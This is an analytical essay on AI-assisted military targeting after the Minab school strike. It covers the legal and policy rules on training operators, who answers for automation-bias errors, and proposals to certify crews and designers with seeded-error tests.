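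These explanations could all be true. An old record could have produced the error, a confident recommendation could have discouraged people from questioning it, and a shortage of experts could have left nobody who knew what to look for. The unpublished inquiry probably contains facts that would show how much each mattered.

| Fact to establish | What the answer would show |
| --- | --- |
| Was the site on a strike list before Maven recommended it? | If so, Maven did not introduce the error, though it may have moved the school up to the first day |
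| What was the newest image in the file, and did the screen show its date? | A recent image would point to the reviewers' skill or attention. An undated old one would point to the data and the interface |
| How long did reviewers spend on each target, and how many did they reject? | Very short reviews with almost no rejections would suggest that approval had become a formality |
| Did anyone vet the target, and how experienced was that person? | A skipped step would point to commanders, and a careless check by a novice to the shortage of experts |
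| How often were old records wrong for targets that staff had chosen without Maven? | A similar error rate would strengthen the case that the database was mainly to blame |

As an experiment, the Pentagon could also mix the Minab file with files on genuine targets and give them to experienced and junior reviewers who had not heard about the case. Some would have three minutes per file and others 30, and half of each group would see Maven's recommendation. If the experienced reviewers with 30 minutes found the school and those with three did not, more training would be the wrong remedy.

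A lack of time on the day probably does not explain the strike. The record had been wrong for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. The hypothetical team of 20 reviewers could have spent half an hour checking each of the first 1,000 targets and finished in just over two days. A Patriot crew that sees a missile symbol coming towards it cannot choose to take more time, but commanders decide how long reviewers get for deliberate targets, so a rushed review partly reflects the commanders' priorities.

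The pressure probably grew later in the war. Shanahan recalled that commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of any conflict, and he worried that staff would begin "rubber-stamping" them. According to O'Connor, Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. A headquarters that still wants a high daily count must then find new targets quickly or accept weaker ones, and either makes careful review harder.

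### More checking, some of it by AI

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using AI this way could work very well, even though some people blame AI for the failure it is meant to fix. The Decoder describes proposed software that would compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Shanahan also thinks software could have flagged the school this way.

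In the earlier example with 5,000 targets, 250 were wrong and the reviewers approved 231 of them. Suppose a checking program flags 90 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones. That makes about 460 flagged files, which the same 20 reviewers have time to check properly. If they catch 80 per cent of the wrong targets in those files, 70 get through instead of 231. Part of the gain comes from having skilled people check the files that are most likely to be wrong.

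The gain depends on the checker using information that the recommending software lacks. A checker that drew on the same outdated database would have found nothing wrong at Minab. Reviewers might also stop looking at files that the checker did not flag, as the students in the Berlin experiments did when their aid flagged nothing. Central Command could test for this by planting files with known errors that the checker misses and counting how many the reviewers find.

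The hardest thing to fix may be how the military learns from a strike that has gone wrong. CNN's sources said that analysts finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment within a week, and that both pointed to American responsibility. Leaders did not order the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, and it had not begun by early July. Central Command also limited the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers, although the information might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. A US official told CNN, however, that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. Either way, reviewers elsewhere worked through similar files for months without a full account of the mistake.

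Lewis considers this kind of follow-up more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because without it nobody can tell whether a tool is making things better or worse. He also observes that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. A warning to reviewers when imagery is old would be an obvious feature to ask for.

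Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was very probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses listed there included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the list, so the people who could have supplied review times and rejection rates did not take part.

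Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October asking when the Pentagon would release its Minab inquiry. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

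## What law and policy require of training, and who answers when it is missing

Treaties oblige states to teach their forces the law of war, but not how to use an automated system. Rules requiring or recommending that training appear in internal policies, which a defence ministry can rewrite, or in voluntary statements. Even if the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry into the Minab strike found that poorly trained staff had reviewed the target, that would not show that anyone had broken a rule on training.

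### The law of armed conflict

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has accepted, require governments to include the conventions in military instruction. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, adds that commanders must ensure that their subordinates "are aware of their obligations", and that legal advisers must be available to help with this instruction. An analyst could learn the rules protecting schools through this instruction and still not think to check how old a database entry is.

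Article 57 of the protocol is a better basis for demanding competence. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, and people who cannot interpret their own screens can verify little. States usually take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. On that reading, an untrained operator with ten seconds to decide can meet the duty by doing very little. But better training was feasible for the people who planned the operation months earlier. I think a state should not be able to reduce its duty by neglecting training, though the treaty does not spell this out.

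Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the weapon, not its crew, but a reviewer could reasonably conclude that a weapon is lawful only when used by people who know its limits. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

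### American and British policy

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is much more specific. Interfaces must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must establish training and procedures, review them periodically and certify that operators have been trained. Before some autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must also verify that the interface, procedures and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, which is closer to a test of competence than certifying that operators have been trained.

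The senior review does not apply to weapons that people supervise while defending bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. This exemption covers Aegis and many uses of Patriot. Systems with some of the longest records of shooting down the wrong aircraft are therefore exempt from the most demanding check, although the rules on interfaces and training still apply to them. Because the directive governs weapons, it also does not clearly cover an analyst who accepts or rejects targets in Maven.

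The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, although it must notify congressional committees within 30 days. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. These appear to include the directive's training rules.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers AI throughout the ministry, including decision aids. It calls for suitably qualified and experienced people throughout a system's life, and each defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for AI. It therefore applies to the ministry's own designers as well as operators, but it can bind suppliers only through their contracts. Defence organisations largely decide what counts as qualified.

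### Voluntary commitments and the Geneva talks

The United States initiated the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It asks states to train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This includes a commander who approves a Maven recommendation. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether states comply.

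Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows that the convention's expert group was already calling for adequate operator training in 2023.

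The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), went into more detail. It recommended, using "should", that states provide understandable interfaces, test weapons in realistic simulations, train people in what a weapon can and cannot do in the conditions they expect, and reduce automation bias and bias in data. But it used "must" for accountability, which would have required states to take steps including holding individuals accountable and investigating possible violations.

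Several delegations tried to strengthen or clarify these provisions in September 2026. Automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) record that Ukraine wanted the word "must" used for the measures against bias, because it regards them as part of the precautions states are already required to take. Britain wanted training for the whole chain of command, especially the people operating the weapons. In March, Stop Killer Robots had asked in *Box IV* (2026) for that section of the draft to become legally binding.

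The chair instead softened some of the text. A revised draft on 3 September no longer required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, only that these could be understood. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. This small change matters for training because a clear manual might satisfy the new wording even if nobody had read it, whereas showing that operators understood the weapon would require a test. Another new phrase called for human judgement "as feasible". Sri Lanka objected that it could turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference", according to the United Nations transcript of the following session.

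There was little agreement at the same session on reviewing weapons after an upgrade. The United States could not accept the paragraph that called for such reviews, and Russia thought it redundant. Yet an upgrade is when someone should ask whether operators need retraining, since a crew may know only how the old version fails.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the text created no new obligations and that "must" referred only to duties a state already had.

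The report defines an autonomous weapon as one "capable of" finding, selecting and attacking a target without intervention by its operator. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this definition. Maven would not if a person approves each target, but EJIL: Talk! argues that parts of a wider network might count because they could feed information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review sensors and data software that they do not now treat as weapons.

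As of December 2026, the training provisions are not binding on any state. At the convention's review conference in November, most states initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Delegates changed it to "elaborate" on the last morning. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

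| Rule | Who must have training | In what | Standard | Who checks | What follows from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I (binding on parties) | Armed forces | Law of war | "Aware of their obligations", in the protocol | The state and its commanders | Possible state responsibility, and command responsibility if subordinates commit crimes |
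| US Directive 3000.09 (binding within the department) | Operators and commanders | The weapon's capabilities, limits and procedures | Able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | Armed services, and senior officials for some new weapons | Officials can withhold approval |
| JSP 936 (binding within the ministry) | People who develop and use AI | Their own roles | Suitably qualified and experienced | Each defence organisation | Internal action |
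| Political Declaration (voluntary) | People who use or approve AI | Capabilities, limits and automation bias | "Sufficiently understand" | Each state | No penalty |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 (not binding) | Operators and the chain of command | Instructions, capabilities and limits | "Appropriate" training | Each state | No penalty for poor training |

None of these rules sets a measurable level of skill, such as the share of wrong recommendations that an operator must catch. Leaving numbers out of an international text is defensible, because a level that suits an analyst with half an hour would make no sense for an air defence crew with ten seconds. Australia similarly argued in Geneva that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. But somebody then has to define "enough" for each system and job, or no operator can clearly fall short of the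 standard.

Designers get even less attention. The American directive and the Geneva draft regulate what designers produce, requiring testing and readable interfaces. Of the five, only JSP 936 clearly addresses the designers' own competence.

Some limits on weapons reduce the need for training. In its August 2026 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, so attacking it requires up-to-date knowledge of how it is being used. A tank is much less likely to change its role unnoticed. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but the chair's July draft left it out.

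### Can an operator be guilty of trusting a machine?

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, asks whether the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado in 2003 would have committed a war crime if the aircraft had been civilian.

An operator who sincerely believed the target was a missile would probably not be guilty of a war crime. The most relevant crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and the statute recognises a mistake of fact as a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent. Automation bias produces this kind of mistake, so the operator who most fully believed the machine's error may have the best defence. Coco points out that the defence would fail if the operator noticed the error and deliberately let the attack go ahead.

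Some courts have accepted less than full intent. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones, in which a person knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Under that standard, an operator's training affects the verdict. A Patriot operator who had learned how often missile symbols could be false, and fired without checking, would be taking a known risk, while one who had heard only that the software was highly accurate would not. Training in how a system fails should make wrongful attacks rarer, but it also makes the operator easier to convict when one happens.

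Recklessness would still be difficult to prove, because automation bias can be unconscious. Only one of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis realised that the evidence contradicted it. The others' mistake looks more like carelessness or an ordinary failure of memory than recklessness. A prosecutor might answer that operators don't inevitably trust the machine, and cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov was exceptional, so his case is weak evidence of what an average operator could have done.

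National military law can punish carelessness, and it is the more likely route in practice. American service members can be charged with negligent dereliction of duty, but the US *Manual for Courts-Martial* excludes failures that result from "ineptitude". Its example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still does not qualify. An operator who did their best after poor instruction could make a similar argument. Investigators would then have to ask who assigned that operator to the system.

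### Commanders and states

A commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes after failing to take reasonable steps to prevent them. Under the International Criminal Court's rules, this includes crimes that a military commander did not know about but should have. Training could well count as a reasonable step, but this form of liability depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and a badly trained operator who makes an honest mistake may not have committed one. A prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own recklessness or neglect.

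National law has sometimes held the person responsible for training accountable. After the USS John S. McCain collision, a chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty for failing to train sailors properly on the helm controls. The ship's captain also pleaded guilty to dereliction.

Holding a state responsible is easier in principle, because the state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and the claimant usually need not prove what any individual intended. The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule. A mistaken attack may be lawful if the attacker took every feasible precaution, so evidence of poor training helps show that the state could have done more.

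Finding a court to hear that argument is often harder than making it. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, before a judgment, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility. The court therefore never ruled on the crew's training or the ship's displays.

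### Why designers are hard to reach

Designers usually make their mistakes years before a war, in teams where each member controls only a small part of the system. A war crimes prosecutor would have to connect one of those people to a particular unlawful attack and prove that they had the necessary knowledge or purpose. An engineer who didn't realise that jets dive and transponders fail lacks both the knowledge and the purpose.

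Civil lawsuits face other barriers, at least in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because American law barred lawsuits over combat operations, including lawsuits against manufacturers. The families therefore had no chance to prove that a design fault had contributed to the deaths.

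Contractors also have a defence that does not depend on combat. The US Supreme Court held in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The last condition encourages suppliers to report hazards they know about but gives them much less reason to look for others, and an incompetent design team will know about fewer hazards.

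The December draft from the Geneva talks included a paragraph directing states not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, which could have put more pressure on the early stages. The chair deleted it in September because some delegations would not accept "shall" and "should" might have weakened existing law. Germany and several other countries regretted the deletion and wanted future negotiations to return to the subject.

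### The moral crumple zone

Investigators may concentrate on the operator because designers are out of reach and senior commanders are hard to prosecute. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to a failure in an automated system can take the blame even when they had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

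An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director over the F/A-18, although other people had designed the system and improvised the launcher procedure. Iran's response to Flight 752 looks similar. In 2023 a military court convicted ten people and gave by far the longest sentence to the commander of the missile unit. The punishment was not simply scapegoating if the commander fired without permission, but senior officials had also left the airspace open.

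The idea fits the USS Gettysburg case less well. The ship's captain had real authority, and investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong even on the information available at the time. Faulty equipment does not excuse every decision made while using it, so an inquiry has to establish what the operator could have known and done.

Supporters of a clear training duty can argue that it would move blame upwards. If a named officer has to certify that each operator can do the job, investigators can ask what the officer tested and why the operator passed. Blame moved upwards in a similar way after the McCain collision and another fatal collision that summer. In addition to the cases against the McCain's captain and chief petty officer, the Navy removed the admirals in charge of its Seventh Fleet and its surface forces.

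A certificate can also shift blame back down to the operator. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado officially counted as fully trained. Because the American directive requires only proof of training, the certifying officer could produce the course records after an accident and leave the operator to explain the mistake. A certificate based on a realistic test would make that harder, because investigators could compare the test with the conditions at the time of the accident.

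The certifying officer also needs the authority to keep an unprepared crew off duty and to demand changes to equipment that is too difficult to use safely. Otherwise, making the officer responsible for certification may only add another person to blame. The McCain's chief petty officer was responsible for teaching sailors to use a console whose written procedures did not explain how to transfer control.

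## How operators, crews and designers could be certified

The US Army and the US Navy have run similar air defence systems for decades but prepare and certify their crews differently. In a 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can identify an object, rank it as a threat and fire without waiting for a person, and both also let the crew identify objects by hand. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for combat, while Navy doctrine and training favoured human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track. The Navy warned them in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be faulty.

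Biggs (2008), in *Missile Defense Certification*, a master's thesis by a naval officer, compares how the two services certified crews for missile defence.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges the crew | Its own battalion | An outside training group, joined by staff from the ship's immediate superior |
| What the crew must show | Drills from a gunnery manual | Increasingly complex scenarios, qualified teams, working equipment, and graduates from at least 80 per cent of the required schools |
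| What follows | Usually more training in the theatre of war | Usually a similar event a few months later, and an exercise every quarter |
| Records | No comparable database, which Biggs recommended the Army consider | Detailed results for each ship in a shared database |

DVIDS, the US military's news service, describes one Patriot certification in Texas, where the master evaluator belonged to the battalion seeking the certificate.

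Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army built in a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that each approach has its own risks. The dates weaken that comparison, because the Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 and may reflect what the Navy learned from the disaster rather than how it had trained that crew. The ship's tapes also make the Vincennes a doubtful example of people overruling a machine.

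Differences in the systems' missions could explain as much as the services' habits. A cruiser has a large crew, while a Patriot battery in 2003 might have two people at a console and a poor radio link. The number of opportunities for error matters too. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the think tank CNAS, counts 60 Patriot batteries deployed during the invasion of Iraq, which together had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

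Nobody has published a comparable figure for Aegis, so error rates cannot be calculated from the two records. Outside examiners did not prevent the USS Gettysburg from firing on American jets in 2024 either.

The Army could measure what outside examiners add by sending Navy-style examiners to randomly chosen batteries just after their own battalions had passed them. The examiners would run unfamiliar scenarios and count the crews that failed. If many did, it would mean battalions were passing crews who could not handle unfamiliar situations.

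### What each kind of approval means

The Navy uses separate organisations to train, qualify and certify crews for Aegis Ashore, a land-based version of Aegis in Romania. *Aegis Ashore Team Trainer Pilot Class Graduates* (Kline, 2015) describes how the first crew spent eight weeks on a complete replica of the system in Virginia. One organisation taught the crew for five weeks, a second ran a week of qualification, and a third ran two weeks of certification, so the instructors did not decide whether their own students passed.

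Four terms are worth separating:

- Course completion means that a person finished the instruction.
- Qualification, in the US Strategic Command definition that Biggs quotes, means demonstrating proficiency in a skill to an established standard.
- Certification approves a qualified crew for operational missions.
- Currency limits how long that approval lasts without recent practice or a retest.

An experienced operator might qualify without taking the course, and a certified crew's skills can lapse after a few months away from the console. The Navy's requirement for graduates from 80 per cent of the listed schools measures course completion, while its scenarios come closer to measuring competence. Recertification checks whether a crew's skills are still current. Navy Warfare Development Command gives the example of the destroyer USS Ross, which was recertified for missile defence in 2016.

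A certificate should also state its scope. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that calling a weapon reliable only makes sense if you say who is using it, for what and where. A marine who keeps sand out of a rifle will get better results in a desert than a beginner with the same rifle. By that reasoning, a Patriot certificate should name the software version and the test conditions, such as ballistic missiles with many friendly aircraft nearby. A crew that passed with no other aircraft nearby would need another test before working beside a busy airfield.

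### Building the test

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College study, proposes a certificate for people who operate autonomous weapons. The Army would record it as a "skill identifier", a code in a soldier's file, separate from the one it already gives to engineers of autonomous systems. Candidates would earn it through classwork and evaluated simulated missions, much as the Army trains soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes. Deveraux does not set the pass marks, which are the hardest part of the design.

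Examiners would have to start with a task analysis. Hawley and Mares recommend listing what people must do in the job, breaking those tasks into smaller activities, including mental ones, and writing scenarios that call for each activity. For example, deciding whether a missile symbol is really a missile involves checking the track's height and speed, remembering which friendly aircraft are due, and knowing how often identification signals fail and which mode the battery is in. They want examiners to judge the whole job using benchmark scenarios of known difficulty.

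The scenarios then need seeded errors, which examiners plant among correct recommendations. These should include false labels, missed targets and out-of-date records, since the Berlin experiments found that experience of one kind of failure did not protect people against another. For a machine-learning system, the best errors to use are the model's real mistakes, which testers can collect by running it on new images. If instructors invent the mistakes, operators may learn to spot the kinds that instructors invent instead of the kinds the model makes.

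The test needs one pass mark for wrongful acceptance and another for wrongful rejection. In the earlier model, p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones the operator catches, and f the share of right ones the operator rejects. Let A be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and B the harm from rejecting a right one. Checking does more good than accepting everything only if:

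- p·c·A > (1−p)·f·B, which means c/f > [(1−p)/p]·(B/A)

If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and accepting a wrong one is as harmful as rejecting a good one, an operator's review reduces total harm only if the share of wrong recommendations they reject is more than 19 times the share of good ones they reject. An operator who catches 90 per cent of the wrong recommendations must therefore reject fewer than 4.7 per cent of the good ones. If a wrong strike is ten times as harmful as a missed opportunity, the first share needs to be only 1.9 times the second.

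The limit on wrongful rejection gets tighter as the machine improves. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and wrong strikes are still ten times as harmful as wrongful rejections, operators who catch 90 per cent of errors do more harm than good if they reject more than about 0.9 per cent of the correct recommendations. Armed forces therefore can't set one pass mark and keep it for the life of a system. They also have to decide openly how much worse one error is than the other, which is a moral and military judgement that can't be derived from statistics.

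### How many errors to plant

An operator who catches all 29 errors planted in a test has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, a catch rate of at least 90 per cent. An operator who catches 90 per cent of errors has a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n independent errors in a row, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 29. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent takes a perfect score on 299 errors.

A test that allows no misses is short but fails many good operators. The table gives four tests that all demonstrate a 90 per cent catch rate with the same confidence.

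| Seeded errors | Misses allowed | Chance that an operator who catches 95% passes | Chance that an operator who catches 98% passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% |

More than three-quarters of operators with a true catch rate of 95 per cent would fail the shortest test. If operators could retake it until they passed, weak ones would eventually pass by luck, and the certificate would no longer be evidence of competence. A service that is short of crews may save money by paying for the longer test.

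Suppose errors make up 5 per cent of recommendations and each recommendation takes 30 seconds. Each seeded error then comes with 19 correct recommendations, and the 20 together take ten minutes. The 29-error test therefore lasts nearly five hours and the 299-error test about 50. The correct recommendations also test for wrongful rejection. In the shorter test, an operator who rejects no more than 18 of the 551 correct recommendations has shown a wrongful rejection rate below 5 per cent.

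Examiners could shorten the test by making half the recommendations wrong, but the operators' scores would probably be too high, because people check more carefully when errors are common. The errors also have to be independent. Testing an operator on 29 versions of a diving jet with a dead transponder provides little more evidence than testing on one.

A simulator for this purpose has to run the actual software, reproduce the displays, inject faults into the identification and communications equipment, and record every decision. It also needs a large supply of scenarios, because trainees soon learn to game familiar ones. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria* shows that building such a supply is practical. By 1988 Army researchers had developed more than 200 training and test scenarios, indexed them by difficulty and built an automated scoring system. If each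 scenario contained one error, 200 would be enough for six sets of 29 but not for one set of 299.

Services could pool crews' results to show a 99 per cent catch rate for the whole group. Eleven crews that each caught all 29 errors would have caught 319 between them, enough to show an average catch rate of at least 99 per cent. Services would learn much less about the weakest crew from the pooled result.

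Airport security has another way to collect evidence over time. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts and records whether the screener notices them. A targeting headquarters could plant false target files in the same way, provided the software removed them before anyone could order a strike. Doing this on a live missile battery would be far too dangerous.

### Crews, examiners and updates

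Testing operators individually misses errors that arise from how they work together. Suppose two operators each catch 80 per cent of errors. If they check independently, only 4 per cent get past both, but if the second repeats whatever the first says, 20 per cent do. A whole-crew test can reveal whether the second operator is checking independently. The Navy's *Surface Force Training Manual* includes a final evaluation in which a ship's crew carries out several combat missions at once while dealing with complex damage or equipment failures. For the Army's advanced Patriot Top Gun course, the *Individual Student Assessment Plan (ISAP)* (2022) has students present a panel of experts with a plan for defending an area. This is a good test of planning but provides little evidence of how well students make decisions in ten seconds.

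Certifiers could require a crew to take a short test after any change in its key positions and a full test after several changes. This would be more workable than having the crew's certificate lapse whenever anyone left, because routine postings would then invalidate most certificates within a year.

The examiner should belong to a different chain of command from the crew, have the authority to keep the crew off duty, and report how many crews fail. If every crew passed year after year, that would be a reason to review the test. Examiners should also vary their scenarios between units, because crews that all prepare for the same test could develop the same blind spot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* points out that different people rarely make exactly the same mistake, which limits the damage from any one mistake.

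Users can easily lose competence when software is updated. Kahn and colleagues report that car makers send new driver-assistance software to vehicles with written notes but no exam. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 over misuse of its steering software, the update added warnings but no training. Kahn and colleagues recommend that governments and organisations consider requalifying users when a technology changes.

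When a weapon's software is updated, the retest could depend on what changed. A security patch that does not affect behaviour might need only a notice. If the model starts making different mistakes, operators should be tested on a new sample of them, and if the modes or displays change, the whole crew should return to the simulator. The examiner has to classify each update, because a supplier or commander in a hurry has a reason to call every change minor.

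### Certifying designers

Testing operators can't fix a bad requirement or a misleading data set, so a complete certification scheme would cover designers too. Existing schemes offer three models, each addressing part of the problem.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires organisations to ensure that the people responsible for safety work are competent. When judging competence, organisations have to consider the consequences of failure, the novelty of the design, and each person's knowledge of the technology and its use. The standard also calls for more independent assessment when the consequences of failure are more severe. These criteria are sensible, but organisations largely judge their own staff, and they can easily accept degrees and course certificates in place of evidence of what people can do.

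The Pentagon's workforce framework defines AI jobs, including specialists in AI testing and in AI risks and ethics, and lists the tasks and knowledge for each. This gives managers a common vocabulary. But the roles are general, so a qualified AI tester may still know nothing about artillery or how long crews leave a Patriot battery running. The framework is also of limited use while the Pentagon cannot say which of its jobs need AI skills.

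Aviation regulators approve organisations as well as individuals. In Europe, a company that designs airliners must show that it has enough qualified staff and a system for independently checking its own claims of compliance, and the regulator can withdraw its approval. Britain's Military Aviation Authority runs a similar scheme for military aircraft. Organisational approval comes closer to solving the problem Jaffe faced at RCA, because a company would have to show how it handles engineers' objections.

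Pilots need a type rating for each type of large aircraft, which shows they can fly that type. The rating gave little protection in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, because the people deciding what counted as a new type had underestimated the change from earlier 737s. According to Kahn and colleagues, Boeing added software that could push the nose down but did not explain it adequately to pilots. Pilots of earlier 737s could move to the MAX after a short computer course, and the US regulator required simulator training only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

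A scheme for military AI could approve the contractor as an organisation and test the people in a few critical roles, such as those in charge of requirements, data, interfaces and testing. Seeded errors would work here too. An examiner could give a test engineer a data set with mislabelled decoys, near-identical images in both the training and test sets, and no pictures of snow, then ask the engineer to state the model's limits. A requirements writer could spend a day with a crew and then identify what was missing from a draft specification. Such tests would be much cheaper than a simulator.

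They would still not make a manager listen, so the organisation's approval should depend on its giving named engineers the right to take an objection directly to the examiner. None of these models has been tested in a trial comparing certified and uncertified design teams. Flying has become very safe under the aviation rules, but aircraft, air traffic control and accident investigation all improved over the same period.

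### Handlers instead of users

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) proposes a closer relationship between operator and machine, modelled on soldiers who work with combat dogs. A dog has an opaque mind and may disobey, but an experienced handler learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks people should similarly act as handlers of opaque AI systems, not simply as users.

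Under the proposal, handlers would join the AI's training, see the data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they could halt a strike that seemed too dangerous, and they would be responsible for the outcome. Afterwards, they would help technicians investigate failures and have a say in retraining. This would give handlers knowledge that a course on the finished product would leave out, and give designers regular contact with someone who knows the work.

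Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* draws a related lesson from a 2013 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's certification and continued training could be enough evidence of its reliability to justify a search. Just as a dog trains with its handler, a weapon that keeps learning would need continued training with people. The court also said that controlled tests measure a dog's reliability better than its record on patrol, because nobody usually finds out about the drugs it misses. The errors an operator misses also usually go undiscovered, which is a good reason to test operators with planted errors.

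Wood acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in important ways. A fault can spread through a network to many weapons at once, and machines fail because of bad data or enemy interference rather than fear. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. One suggested remedy is to pair the handler with the software, so that the handler keeps the same partner when a drone is lost.

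Wood's reliance on familiarity and well-founded "gut feelings" is harder to accept. Familiarity with a machine that usually works can make people complacent, and Wood concedes that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well. A retrained model may also fail in situations where it did not fail before, whereas a dog changes little from month to month. Maven has far too many users for all of them to take part in its development, although each headquarters might have a few handlers.

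An army could easily test the central claim by randomly assigning half of its trainees to help train and break a classifier while the others took an ordinary course of the same length. Both groups would then look at several hundred new images and predict which ones the classifier would get wrong. If the first group predicted no better than the second, working closely with the classifier would have made them more confident without making them better at predicting its errors.

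### Should certification be mandatory?

The argument for making certification compulsory has five premises:

1. More competent operators and designers cause fewer wrongful attacks.
2. A test can identify who is competent.
3. Without a rule, armed forces will use people who are not ready.
4. Examiners will refuse people who fail, even when commanders need them.
5. The benefits outweigh the cost and delay.

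The first premise holds only where a person had the evidence and time to prevent the error, so certification would do little about a false record that nobody can check. Even where certification works, some errors will remain. If a system mislabelled 100 friendly aircraft during a war, crews who caught 99 per cent of the errors would still shoot down one aircraft on average, compared with ten if they caught 90 per cent.

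The second premise has less evidence behind it. Seeded errors measure performance in a simulator, and no study described here shows that the scores predict performance in combat. The short-range air defence researchers proposed their cut-off scores while tests of validity were still pending. Armed forces could begin to gather this evidence by comparing crews' scores with their later results in large unscripted exercises. The third premise has better support, because the Army sent Patriot crews to war in 2003 with an entry-level certificate.

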